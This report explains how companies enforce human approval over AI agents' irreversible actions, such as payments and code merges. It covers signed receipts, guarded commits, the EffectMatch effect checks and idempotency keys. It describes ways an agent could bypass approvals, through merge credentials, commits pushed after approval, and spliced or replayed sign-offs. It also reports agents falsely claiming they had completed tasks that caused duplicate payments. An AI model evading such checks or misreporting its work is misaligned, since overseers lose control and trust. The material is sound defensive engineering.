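These rules have supporting models in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves between states, and Alloy, a tool that searches for counterexamples to claims about a system. According to Schrock, the models establish that the state machine allows no replay, self-approval, bypass or commitment on partial approval. They don't cover the passkey challenge, the approver directory, the log's summaries or the agent's stated reason for asking.

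EMILIA Protocol counts 26 theorems in its TLA+ specification, and 35 facts and 15 assertions in its Alloy model. In Alloy, a fact is an assumption built into the model and an assertion is a claim for the tool to test, so the 35 facts aren't results. The company's promotional page lists these figures under the words "We proved it" and says that an authorization, meaning the approval rather than the payment, can be consumed "exactly once". Schrock's draft makes the narrower claim that it can be consumed at most once within one consumption domain.

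A separate Alloy model covers approval by several people. One of its properties, NoHumanFillsTwoSlots, is weaker than its name suggests, since Schrock acknowledges that one person with two registered identities can still fill two slots.

The clearest formal evidence for single use is a model in Tamarin, the prover Kodathala and colleagues used for Agent Step-Up. The model combines a signed challenge, approvals from two different people, limits on authority, revocation, consumption and execution. Tamarin verified ten claims about it, including that the proposer can't approve the action and that each execution has its own consumption.

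Tamarin found counterexamples to two further claims, which describe deliberately weakened versions. In the version without consumption, the same receipt can lead to two executions. The other version doesn't require the exact registry of who has authority, so the service can accept an outdated or conflicting copy.

Single use follows from the Tamarin model's rules, because each registered action creates only one linear fact for an execution to use up. Telling Tamarin to ignore any sequence with two executions would have assumed this result.

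Schrock also has a smaller Tamarin model of the receipt alone, with exactly two approvers who must both sign. This *2-of-2* arrangement matches the company's basic policy for Alder. The model's result doesn't extend to two out of three approvers or to the example with four, and surplus sign-offs can't occur in it because everyone has to sign.

The larger model assumes perfect signatures and doesn't cover errors in reading JSON, mistakes in adding up amounts, wrong clocks, collusion or whether the bank pays exactly once. EMILIA Protocol reruns its TLA+ and Alloy checks whenever the code changes. This catches new mistakes in the models, but Schrock points out that rerunning a proof doesn't extend what it covers.

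### What the tests cover

The bundle check has one reference program, written in TypeScript and JavaScript, and 27 generated test cases. The cases include a correct bundle, a changed action, the wrong approvers, a revoked key, an unavailable policy and sign-offs spliced from two attempts. The program and its tests come from the same repository, so both could share a misunderstanding of the draft without any test failing.

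EMILIA Protocol also has receipt-checking programs in JavaScript, Python and Go. All three give the same results on its published test cases, known as *vectors*. Schrock describes this agreement as a consistency check, not independent confirmation, because the programs share a repository.

The best outside evidence is a verifier that someone else wrote in another programming language, Rust. On 11 July 2026 it passed 164 test vectors in 16 groups. Schrock notes that this result doesn't cover the current, larger set of vectors, and that the available statement about how the verifier was written predates the version that passed. Schrock therefore doesn't yet accept the verifier as a strict *clean-room* implementation, meaning one written from the specification without using the existing code.

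The July result also can't confirm the bundle's defence against splicing, because the bundle format first appeared in version 11 of the draft, on 9 August. The test evidence for that defence consists of the 27 cases from EMILIA Protocol's own repository.

None of these tests shows that a company's payment service consumes approvals atomically. The reference software includes a helper that models the step from bundle to grant, but the company has to supply the database and make the step atomic there. The company can test this by sending one approved bundle to every copy of its service at once, repeating this with many approved attempts on a test account, and counting the payments. The test should also include two bundles from the same attempt with no signer in common.

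## Guarded Commits: checking that every required approval was passed

EMILIA's check starts from a fixed list of the people who must approve an action. In a longer workflow, the approval an action needs can depend on earlier steps, such as which files an agent changed, so the executor must also account for the route the workflow took. The guarded-commit design by Bindschaedler and colleagues includes that route in the final check.

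In their example, a coding agent opens a *pull request*, a proposal to change a program's shared code. The changes affect source files, tests and deployment settings, which control how the program runs once it is live. A reviewer reads the *diff*, the list of added and removed lines, along with the test results. If the reviewer approves, the workflow merges the change into the shared code. Suppose the program sends the company's supplier payments. A later correction can't undo payments already sent, so the workflow treats the merge as irreversible.

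### Steps, barriers and the ledger

The workflow is a graph of steps joined by arrows, with no loops. A step can retrieve information, run an automatic check, ask for a decision or perform the final action. A step that asks for a decision is called a *barrier* because the workflow can't continue until it has an answer. Each barrier specifies the action it protects, the kind of reviewer who may answer, the evidence that reviewer must see, and whether the reviewer may approve, reject or edit.

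When the reviewer answers, the system adds a record to the *ledger*, a list whose existing entries nobody can change. The record includes a snapshot of the evidence and the version of the software that displayed it, so an auditor can later reconstruct the page the reviewer saw. The record doesn't include anything the reviewer saw elsewhere, such as a message from a colleague.

The executor in this design is the *adapter*. Only the adapter holds the credential for merging, and it checks the ledger before it acts. A separate *transaction manager* gives each run an identifier, which serves as the attempt identifier. The adapter accepts only records made for the current run and uses each record only once. An approval from an earlier run can count only through a deliberate reuse procedure.

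An attacker who controls the agent can prevent a merge but can't forge an approval. The guarantee fails if the attacker controls the adapter, the transaction manager, the ledger service or the program that validates plans.

### Keeping the merge credential away from the agent

None of this helps if the agent can merge the change itself. On GitHub, an agent can easily be given that ability by accident, because it needs permission to write to the repository's contents to push its work to a branch, and GitHub's merge interface requires the same permission, according to its documentation. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that commands run by coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor can typically access the user's own credentials.

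They suggest three ways to confine the credential:

- The transaction manager creates a short-lived token for one run, one merge step and one version of the change, and gives it only to the adapter.
- The network blocks the agent from the merge address, and a proxy forwards a merge request only after checking the approval.
- The agent runs in a sandbox where its tools can't read the credential and can only ask the adapter to act.

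They leave it to each company to make one of these work with its own tools. Some GitHub products already do part of this. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes automated workflows in which the agent has no secrets and can only read from GitHub. The system holds the agent's proposed changes until the agent has finished, then uses ordinary code to check them. For example, it can limit a run to three new pull requests, and it removes any secrets from the text. GitHub also prevents its Copilot cloud agent, which writes code on request, from approving or merging a pull request.

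These controls limit what the agent can do, but they don't check that a person approved a particular change. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a control that does require approval, where a job can't read certain secrets until a required reviewer approves the job. Once approved, the job can use those secrets for anything in its script, whereas the adapter performs only the approved action.

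### An approval on the wrong branch

Suppose changes to deployment settings need a security reviewer, while other changes need an ordinary code reviewer. The workflow has two paths to the merge:

```
read change -> run checks -> source files only   -> code review     -> merge
                          -> deployment settings -> security review -> merge
```

Before the run, a validator examines every path in the plan. For each one, it records when the workflow takes that path, what kind of barrier the path needs, and which barriers qualify. The result for this workflow is:

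| Path taken | Only the code reviewer approved | Only the security reviewer approved |
|---|---|---|
| Source files only | merge | blocked |
| Deployment settings | blocked | merge |

Suppose the agent's change includes a new deployment setting, but the orchestrator, the program that starts each step, has a fault and sends the change to the code reviewer. The code reviewer approves it. The orchestrator then follows the lower path, skips the security review and calls the adapter to merge the change.

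The approval is genuine and covers the exact diff, so a program that checked only for any human approval in this run would merge the change. The adapter blocks the merge because the code review is on a different path.

The adapter needs a *witness*, a record of every step and arrow the run followed, to determine which path the run took. Trusted software produces the witness, or the validator reconstructs it from signed records of the individual steps. The language model never supplies the path. The validator also rejects a witness that leaves out a step the plan requires, so the orchestrator can't hide the missing security review.

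A company that wants the same review for every change can put one barrier directly before the merge, so that every path crosses it. In graph theory, that barrier *dominates* the merge. Separate barriers are useful when different changes need different expertise. In either case the policy must be correct, because the adapter will accept a code reviewer's approval of deployment settings if the policy allows it.

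GitHub can already enforce the rule in this small example. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a company can require approvals from up to 15 teams and specify which files each team must review, so changes to deployment settings could require the security team's approval. But this rule depends only on which files changed. A guarded-commit plan could also have a branch that requires a security review if, for instance, the agent read an untrusted web page while writing the code.

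### One policy and one view of the ledger

At the start of a run, the transaction manager records the policy version and the current end of the ledger, for example version 7 and entry 5,210. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this *pinning*. The reviewer's decision must refer to the same policy version and ledger position, and the adapter checks that it does.

Pinning the ledger determines which past decisions the run may reuse. If a reviewer approves something in another run and the system stores that approval as entry 5,215, this run can't use it. An auditor can later work out exactly which decisions were available to the run.

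Because the policy is pinned, the adapter still applies version 7 if the company adopts version 8 while the reviewer is reading. Under Schrock's receipts draft, the payment service instead checks its current policy just before paying. Pinning saves people from signing again after a trivial policy change, but it can let a merge through after the company has tightened its rules. A company that changes its policy because of a security incident should cancel the runs already in progress.

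### When the reviewer edits the change

The adapter also checks that the digest of the change it is about to merge matches the digest in the approval record. This prevents substitution, as the action digest does for the Alder payment.

An edit needs more than one digest. Suppose the agent sets the payment program to try a failed payment five times, and the reviewer reduces this to one:

```
agent's version      retry_limit = 5     digest 1
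reviewer's edit      change 5 to 1       digest 2
approved version     retry_limit = 1     digest 3
```

The system applies the edit to the agent's version by a fixed procedure, confirms that the result has digest 3, and stores all three digests in the record. The adapter then merges only the version with digest 3.

Digest 3 alone would stop a later change. The other two let an auditor separate the agent's proposal from the reviewer's correction, which matters if the live program pays a supplier twice and the company wants to know who introduced the mistake. The design treats the edit and the approval as a single decision, so it doesn't require anyone else to check the reviewer's edit.

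### New commits after an approval on GitHub

According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, GitHub records the state of the diff when someone approves it. Whether the approval survives a later change depends on optional settings. Suppose the company requires two approvals, two people approve, and the agent then pushes another *commit*, a saved set of changes:

| Setting | What the new version needs |
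|---|---|
| Neither option below | no further approval |
| Require approval of the most recent push | approval from one person other than whoever pushed it |
| Dismiss stale approvals | two new approvals |

The middle setting saves work when a pull request has many reviewers, but with it, perhaps only one person has seen the final version. GitHub advises companies to dismiss stale approvals if they are worried about *hijacking*, where someone adds unapproved content to an approved pull request. That is good advice for changes written by an agent, because the agent can push a new commit seconds after the last approval.

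Besides new commits, a diff can change when someone merges a related pull request first or updates the branch with recent changes to the shared code. GitHub compares the two branches from their *merge base*, the last commit they have in common. If either optional setting is on, GitHub also dismisses approvals when the merge base brings in new changes after the review.

According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), GitHub used to combine approvals from separate pull requests if they pointed to the same commit and the same target branch, so a change could go in even though no single pull request had enough approvals. As with the two Alder attempts, comparing digests wouldn't have prevented this splicing. Since that update, an approval counts only toward the pull request where the reviewer gave it.

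Before this update, a developer could also create a merge on their own computer, include unreviewed changes, and push the result. GitHub now compares the merge with the one it would have created, and rejects it if the contents differ.

Refusals still carry over between pull requests on GitHub, which blocks a fully approved pull request while another open one for the same commit has a pending or rejected review. With a similar rule for Alder, the compliance officer's refusal in attempt 1 would block attempt 2 until someone dealt with it. On GitHub, though, anyone with write access to the repository can dismiss a blocking review if the reviewer is unavailable. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) announced an option to limit dismissals to chosen people, teams or apps.

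A program that merges code can add its own check by sending GitHub's merge interface the identifier of the commit it expects. GitHub returns an error if the pull request now points to a different commit. The identifier is optional, so an adapter should always send the one for the commit the reviewer approved. When GitHub merges in the background, it cancels the merge if someone pushes a commit after the request. But without the identifier, it accepts whatever commit was current when the request arrived, including one the agent pushed just after the approval.

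By default, branch protection doesn't apply to administrators, so a company shouldn't run its adapter with an administrator's token unless it changes that setting.

A GitHub approval might not come from a person. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot, its AI reviewer, submit approvals that count toward the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. A new commit dismisses Copilot's approval just as it would a person's. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if Copilot wrote the change and asks someone to review it, that person's approval doesn't count toward the requirement, so somebody else has to approve it too.

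Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that GitHub ties an approval to the diff but not to the evidence the reviewer saw, the policy version or the path. Their four conditions are path coverage, pinning, a matching digest and controlled reuse. None of the agent tools, policy checkers and workflow engines they surveyed met all four without extra configuration.

### Reusing an earlier approval on purpose

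Suppose an agent closes an approved pull request and later opens an identical one. A reviewer may see little point in reading it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the system reuse the earlier decision if it passes three tests:

1. The policy version is the same.
2. The circumstances have the same canonical form.
3. The original reviewer still has the authority that the barrier requires.

For a code change, the canonical form combines the repository, the policy version, the diff and a digest of the automated test results. The system puts files in a standard order and ignores differences such as line endings, but everything else has to match exactly. If one test result has changed, a person has to decide again. The authority test stops the system from relying on an approval from someone who has since lost the right to give it.

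An exact match can still be misleading. Suppose the approved change went live, caused duplicate payments, and the team removed it. If the agent proposes it again and the tests still don't detect the fault, all three tests could pass, and the system would merge the faulty code without a new approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that reuse is safe only if the canonical form contains everything relevant to the decision or an automatic check covers whatever it leaves out. Here the canonical form should record that the team removed the change.

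The same applies to Alder. To carry the controller's sign-off from attempt 1 into attempt 2, a company would have to include the ownership document in the canonical form. Because that document changed between the attempts, the system would ask the controller to sign off again.

When the reuse tests pass, the system writes a new record instead of sending the adapter to the old one, which refers to an earlier run with its own ledger position and evidence snapshot. The new record contains the current values, a pointer to the original decision, and the test results. The adapter can then check it like any other decision, and an auditor can see that nobody reviewed this change again.

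A reused decision can't be the source of another reuse. Each reuse must rely directly on a person's original decision or on an automation rule that the policy allows, so the system can't build a long chain of approvals that each depend on the one before.

An automation rule goes further and skips human review for a whole class of actions. For example, a company might automatically merge documentation changes that pass certain checks. The policy has to specify which changes qualify, what the checks cover, which failures they could miss, and how to reverse a merge. Changes to login code or encryption wouldn't qualify. The system still records every merge, so skipping human review isn't the same as having no barrier.

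### What the tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues first tested the validator on 999 artificial plans, built from 333 branching layouts. The faulty plans had no barrier, the wrong kind of barrier, or barriers on only some of the paths. The validator accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one.

This is good evidence that the algorithm handles those three faults. But the researchers created both the plans and the faults, and no agent tried to get around the adapter or steal its credential. The plans also had no loops. A real workflow that sends code back for correction has to set out each round as a separate group of steps, which limits the number of rounds in advance.

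They then replayed 271,035 past decisions from three public datasets to see how often a system could avoid asking a person. The code reviews come from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests written by five coding agents, with reviews and other details for 33,596 of them. The other two datasets contain translations of Wikipedia articles and writers' responses to suggested text.

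*Avoidance* in the table is the share of all reviews that the system would have skipped. *Disagreement* is the share of all decisions where the system's result differed from the person's decision.

| | Code review | Translation | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Avoidance, reuse only | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement, reuse only | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
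| Avoidance, reuse and rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement, reuse and rules | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |

Exact reuse would have avoided almost no code reviews. Adding the documentation rule would have avoided about 2,800, and the result differed from the recorded decision in roughly 1% of those. That looks promising, but a disagreement doesn't show which decision was right, and one bad merge could do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of avoiding all those reviews.

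The writing figures are much worse. About 38% of the reviews that the system would have skipped had a different recorded decision. One possible reason is that the canonical form contains the preceding text and the prompt but not the suggestion. If a writer rejects one suggestion and accepts another at the same point, the system treats both decisions as made in the same circumstances.

For translation, the rule skipped review of short passages on low-risk subjects if they passed checks on terminology and structure. It avoided another 8.2% of reviews, but its decision differed from the recorded one in about 63% of those cases. In this dataset, a disagreement usually means the translator had edited a draft the system would have published unchanged. Many of the edits that a keyword search could classify appeared to fix awkward phrasing or word order, which the rule didn't check. The search left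 86% of the disagreements unclassified, so the main cause is still unclear.

The ledger records which rule resolved each case, so the researchers could trace the extra disagreements to this one. A company could use the same information to withdraw a bad rule, but only after noticing the problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't recommend using either the translation or the writing setup in practice.

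The replay also recomputed the digest of every saved text or code change, and all 252,386 matched. The remaining translations had no saved result to check. These matches confirm that the system can recover stored content accurately, but not that it would have stopped an unapproved merge.

The datasets contain no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the reuse figures omit the third reuse test. A real system would probably avoid fewer reviews. In a separate check, the researchers assigned made-up credentials, a quarter of them missing, expired or for the wrong role, and the system blocked reuse in every invalid case. This check tests the program's logic but doesn't estimate how often real credentials would fail.

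The tests also don't cover several approvers at one gate. The design leaves that for future work, so it couldn't yet handle the two sign-offs for Alder as they stand. The researchers didn't run the system in a live workflow either. They propose comparing it with GitHub's existing protections on the same work, partly to measure how long it takes with each to trace a change that someone later had to reverse.

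## EffectMatch: changes and failures after approval

A workflow can pass every required approval and still go wrong before the action is complete. EffectMatch, which Zhang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology presented in September 2026, deals with that interval. Their main example is an agent processing invoice 4711. The company approves one change to its database, from "pending" to "paid", and other programs then reconcile the accounts. Three things can go wrong:

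- The company blocks the vendor after the approval, so the payment should no longer go ahead.
- The database makes a second change that nobody approved, such as adding a notification.
- The executor sends a payment request and the reply gets lost, so nobody knows whether the money went out.

In each case the agent's call still has the approved action digest, so checking the digest wouldn't help.

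### Voiding an approval when the facts change

Before the agent acts, the company's application prepares a *manifest*, which lists the records the action may change, the permitted changes and what must stay the same. The agent doesn't write it, because it could then approve its own mistakes. The manifest must be more specific than a command. In one test task, a customer cancels the unshipped part of an order. "Cancel order" doesn't specify which item to keep or how much to refund, so business rules determine that the phone case qualifies and the refund is 35.

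Once a person or a company policy confirms the manifest, EffectMatch ties the approval to the circumstances:

| The approval covers | Example of a change that voids it |
|---|---|
| its source | a different program supplies the approval |
| the state of the task's records | the company blocks the vendor |
| the revision of the plan | the agent changes its plan |
| the task instance | another run of the same task presents the approval |
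| the transaction or request | the approval arrives with a different payment request |

If the company blocks the vendor, the task's records move to a new revision. The approval is still tied to the old one, so EffectMatch rejects the payment. It checks the state before using the approval and again just before saving or sending anything, whereas a guarded commit keeps the policy version from the start of the run.

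This problem occurs in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for three agent products, describing flaws that have all since been fixed. In five, an approval stayed valid after the facts behind it changed. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action that ran.

It is less clear how much of the state an approval should depend on. If somebody adds an audit note to Alder's file, the controller shouldn't have to sign again. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested three checks on a database while another program made harmless changes:

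| Check just before the write | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% |
| Has this record's version number changed? | 80% |
| Do the facts this action depends on still hold? | 0% |

All three checks stopped every unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had listed, but the last check missed all five hazards outside that list. A rule such as "Alder isn't blocked and its account hasn't changed" would similarly miss new sanctions on Alder's bank. The broader checks don't need a complete list of conditions, although a record's version number doesn't reflect changes outside that record. For a payment of 48,000 euros, a few unnecessary requests for approval may be acceptable.

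The executor should also record the version number when it reads the data, rather than take it from the agent's proposal. Zheng and colleagues tried a check that used the number in the proposal, and 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. The models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the changed record.

### A crash at each step

EffectMatch consumes, or *claims*, an approval before the action can have any effect, and a later crash doesn't restore the approval. A stale or expired approval fails before it is claimed.

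For the Alder payment, the executor could crash at four points:

```
check -> A -> claim -> B -> send request -> C -> reply -> D -> save result
```

The table compares this order with an executor that consumes the approval only after the bank has replied:

| Crash | Approval claimed first | Approval consumed after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A: before the claim | unused, Alder unpaid | unused, Alder unpaid |
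| B: before sending | used up, Alder unpaid | unused, Alder unpaid |
| C: before the reply | used up, payment unknown | unused, payment unknown |
| D: after the reply | used up, Alder paid | unused, Alder paid |

Consuming the approval after the payment works better at B, because the restarted executor can still pay. At C it might pay twice, and at D it would pay twice unless something else stopped it. This order is reasonable only when repeating the action does no harm, such as when the action just sets an invoice's status to "paid".

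If the executor claims the approval first and then crashes at B, C or D, it restarts to find a used approval and no saved result, so it can't tell whether Alder has been paid. Saving a note just before sending the request helps, because if there is no note, the request never went out. A crash between saving the note and sending the request still leaves some doubt about whether it was sent. *AID-Guard* (2026) describes a system that records each attempt before sending it and follows the rule that "Response absence is not interpreted as no effect."

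EffectMatch doesn't resend automatically. It blocks the steps that depend on the payment until someone establishes what happened, and it treats a later retry as a new action that needs a new approval, even when the outcome is clear. For example, if the executor crashes before a database change is committed, the database undoes the change but the approval stays used up, so someone has to approve the change again.

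Zhang and colleagues tested crashes on 18 tasks, running each five times. When the program stopped after saving the business result but before recording its success, all 90 results were correct, but none of the dependent steps ran. This failure is safe, but a company needs someone to look for finished work whose dependent steps have not run.

### Single-use approvals and single payments

A single-use approval can leave Alder unpaid, as after a crash at B. The company can also pay twice without using any approval twice.

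Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, give the example of a user who confirms a transfer of 500 dollars. The system issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent asks again, and the system issues a second token for the same confirmation. The second transfer also succeeds, although each token worked only once.

Agents often repeat requests in this way. Xu and colleagues ran three model families through 10,152 simulated cases with an uncertain outcome, and the agents proposed an equivalent call again in 39.8% of them. The rate was 58% when an acknowledgement had gone missing. SUDP, the secret-use protocol described earlier, allowed a fresh grant for the same confirmation in every test.

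The CapLease system keeps one lasting record for each combination of action and confirmation. A repeated request returns the existing record without increasing the number of permitted uses. If the executor crashes, it resumes the same record and retries with the same idempotency key. EffectMatch likewise links each approval to one record, so presenting the approval again doesn't authorize another action. Neither design prevents a duplicate payment if the agent goes back to the controller, who doesn't know about the first payment and approves the same payment as a new one.

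### What an idempotency key adds

The executor chooses an idempotency key before it sends the payment and saves it, so that it can find the same key after a crash. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, recommend how the receiving service should respond:

| What the bank receives | What it should do |
|---|---|
| a new key | make the payment and return the result |
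| the same key and details, after finishing | return the original result |
| the same key and details, while still working | report a conflict |
| the same key with different details | refuse the request |

If the bank follows these rules, the executor can safely resend the Alder payment with the original key after a crash at C.

Checking whether the payment exists before retrying is less safe than using the same key for both requests. Suppose the executor gets no reply, looks at the account and sees no payment. The request may have disappeared, or it may still be waiting in the bank's queue. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no amount of checking can fully solve this, because the two situations look the same. An executor that retries when the request has disappeared will also retry when the request is only late. Waiting works if the bank guarantees a maximum delay,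 but few services publish one. If both requests have the same key, it doesn't matter which arrives first.

Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated runs. When only the reply had gone missing, the strongest models caused a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, they caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. Offering an idempotency key for every action that changed something cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a company can't rely on the agent's report to find double payments.

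The bank has to remember the key long enough to recognize a retry. *Idempotent requests*, documentation from the large payment company Stripe, explains that a key in the first version of Stripe's interface may disappear after 24 hours, and that reusing it then starts a new request. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells companies to stop retrying after 24 hours and look up the payment. Companies also need to look up the payment after some server errors, because Stripe saves the error and returns it on every retry with the same key, even though the payment may have gone through.

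The executor also has to send a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that ACP, a protocol for agent purchases, requires a key in its ordinary web interface but not in its interface for agent tools. Replaying a purchase without a key could repeat both the payment and the order.

### A retry or a new action

An idempotency key works only if the executor can distinguish retries from new requests. Suppose Alder charges 48,000 euros in both March and April. If the executor reuses the March key for April, the bank returns the March result and the April invoice stays unpaid. If it creates a new key when retrying the March payment, the bank may pay the March invoice twice.

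Hong (2026), in *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications*, describes a platform for giving work to agents and tracking it. Hong's tests use a simple rule: a repeated attempt at the same intended effect keeps its operation identifier, and a different effect gets a new one. For Alder, a company could apply the rule like this:

| Situation | Idempotency key | Approval |
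|---|---|---|
| The reply to the March payment got lost | same | the one already consumed |
| The April invoice is due | new | new |
| The March payment needs a different account | new | new, after confirming that the first payment didn't go out |

EffectMatch is stricter in the first situation, since it requires a new approval before a retry.

Hong tested a lost reply by stopping the program after a simulated delivery service had made the delivery but before its reply arrived. When the restarted program could look up the original identifier, it recovered the receipt with one query. When it couldn't, it stopped and left the case for a person. Neither version made a second delivery. Hong ran each setup only once, so the results show that the rule can work but not how reliable it is.

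Companies should be careful about calculating the key from the action's contents. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates it from the agent, the type of action, its details and a block of time. A retry that falls into the next block gets a new key, and two genuine payments with identical details in the same block get the same key. Using the attempt identifier avoids both problems, as long as a technical retry stays within the same attempt.

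### Comparing approved and actual changes

A *trigger* is an instruction stored in a database that runs automatically when certain data changes. In the invoice example, the agent's command only marks invoice 4711 as paid, but a trigger responds by adding a notification:

```
approved   invoice 4711: pending -> paid
actual     invoice 4711: pending -> paid
           notifications: new entry for 4711
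```

The database reports success, and anyone who checks the invoice sees the right status. EffectMatch detects the extra entry as follows:

1. It runs the command in a database transaction that it holds open, so neither change is permanent yet.
2. Its own triggers record every change to the tables it watches, including changes that other triggers make.
3. It compares these records with the manifest.
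4. It finds the extra entry, undoes both changes and saves a rejection.
5. The reconciliation program finds the rejection and doesn't start.

The comparison has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition | Example for invoice 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | the record of changes is complete and matches the approval | only the status changed |
| Diverged | the record is complete but doesn't match | the notification also appeared, or the status didn't change |
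| Indeterminate | EffectMatch can't establish that the record is complete | the log for one table is missing |

An outcome can be indeterminate even if every visible change matches the approval, because the record may be missing an unapproved change. The next step can begin only if the outcome is exact.

A company has to choose how detailed the comparison should be. Counting changes to each table is enough to find the notification, but finding a wrong name in an import of 200 customers requires comparing the values too.

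EffectMatch also makes sure the database saves the version it checked. After a successful comparison, it issues a one-use permit for that version alone. In one test, the program checked an invoice marked "paid" and then tried to use its permit to save a version marked "cancelled", but EffectMatch blocked the save.

EffectMatch can't hold back a bank payment in the same way. For a remote service, it can build the request from the approved manifest and prevent the agent from sending its own, but it can compare the result only afterwards. If the bank also deducted an unapproved fee, the outcome would count as diverged and EffectMatch would stop the dependent steps, but the fee would already have been taken. Recovering it would need its own approval.

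### Tests with deliberate faults

Zhang and colleagues chose twelve public tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. They worked out each approved result beforehand from the customer's request, the starting data and the business rules, without running the tools under test. They then left out a change, repeated one, altered a value or changed an unrelated field.

Some repeated calls had no effect on the final result. The researchers ran each of the 39 combinations of task and fault that did affect it three times, which produced 117 incorrect results. EffectMatch rejected all 117 and kept all 36 correct results from runs without faults. An ordinary workflow that cancelled a task only when a tool reported an error let all 117 through, because the tools reported none. The ordinary workflow also blocked 12 harmless repetitions that EffectMatch accepted.

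A larger test used 206 tasks. This time the approved result was simply the saved result of an earlier run without faults, so the test measures whether EffectMatch can enforce a given target, not whether the target is right. With three runs of each task, the results were:

| | No check | Cancel on tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results without faults | 618 of 618 | 597 of 618 | 618 of 618 |
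| Wrong results saved after omitting a change | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved after repeating a change | 138 | 138 | 0 |

The 21 correct results that the ordinary workflow lost came from tasks that had recovered from an error along the way.

The researchers also removed parts of EffectMatch one at a time, a method called *ablation*:

| Part removed | Test | Failures with the part | Failures without it |
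|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of results | save an incorrect result | 0 of 144 | 144 of 144 |
| Binding to the task instance and starting state | use an approval from another instance | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Single use | present an approval again | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Saved record of a mismatch | start the next step anyway | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In the second row, the business result was correct and only the approval belonged to another run, so comparing results doesn't replace binding the approval. In the third row, each reuse caused another external effect.

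The second row doesn't isolate the protection against a newly blocked vendor, because the researchers removed the bindings to the instance and the starting state together, and the test changed only the instance. A separate test with outdated state gives some evidence of that protection. EffectMatch refused the action in all 20 runs, but so did an ordinary workflow that checked the current state before writing. A company that only needs to catch blocked vendors may not need the whole system.

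Another 80 cases tested how disruptions affect the rest of a workflow. They combined four arrangements of dependent steps with four kinds of disruption, including a failure partway through and a replayed approval, with five examples of each combination. In all 80 cases, EffectMatch kept the steps that had already succeeded, stopped those that depended on a failed one, and passed on an accurate account of the saved state.

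These all-or-nothing results come mostly from fixed commands with planted faults, so repeated runs add little evidence about unexpected failures. EffectMatch was also run in 108 episodes with live agents. Every agent produced the right result, so these episodes show that EffectMatch can work alongside live agents but don't show whether it catches their mistakes.

### Cost and the limits of observation

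On 18 business tasks, EffectMatch took 4.35 times as long as direct execution at the median, but added only 1.08 milliseconds. For a database operation with five changes, checking that it could observe or block every route to a lasting change raised the median time from 13.29 to 29.13 milliseconds. Neither delay matters when a payment waits hours for a signature. On a busy database, however, other work may have to wait, because EffectMatch locks the watched tables from the first reading until the change is complete. The timing tests ran one operation at a time, so they don't measure this effect.

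EffectMatch's larger limitation is that it can compare only the changes it can observe. For its main database, PostgreSQL, a company registers the relevant tables, functions and triggers in advance. Before running a command, EffectMatch checks every way the command could make a lasting change. It must be able to observe or block each one, and it doesn't run the command if there is one it can't classify. It repeats the check before saving, which catches some permission changes made in the meantime.

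This relies on administrators keeping the rest of the setup stable. The tests covered five representative kinds of route, not everything a database or operating system can do. Later effects are also hard to include. If a separate nightly program emails every supplier whose invoice is marked "paid", the emails go out long after EffectMatch has recorded an exact outcome.

Reading back a remote record also may not show what changed it. In tests on GitHub, EffectMatch detected when an issue's title didn't match the intended one, but couldn't determine whether its own request or somebody else had changed it. Similarly, a bank balance that matches the expected amount wouldn't prove that the right payment produced it.

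An exact outcome can still be wrong if the approval was wrong. If the manifest names ALDER-02 and the bank pays ALDER-02, the outcome is exact even if that account belongs to a thief. EffectMatch takes the approval from the company's application, so the application must check that both the controller and the compliance officer signed in the same attempt. In the main tests, the approval came from a prepared specification or a saved result, not from people reviewing a request.
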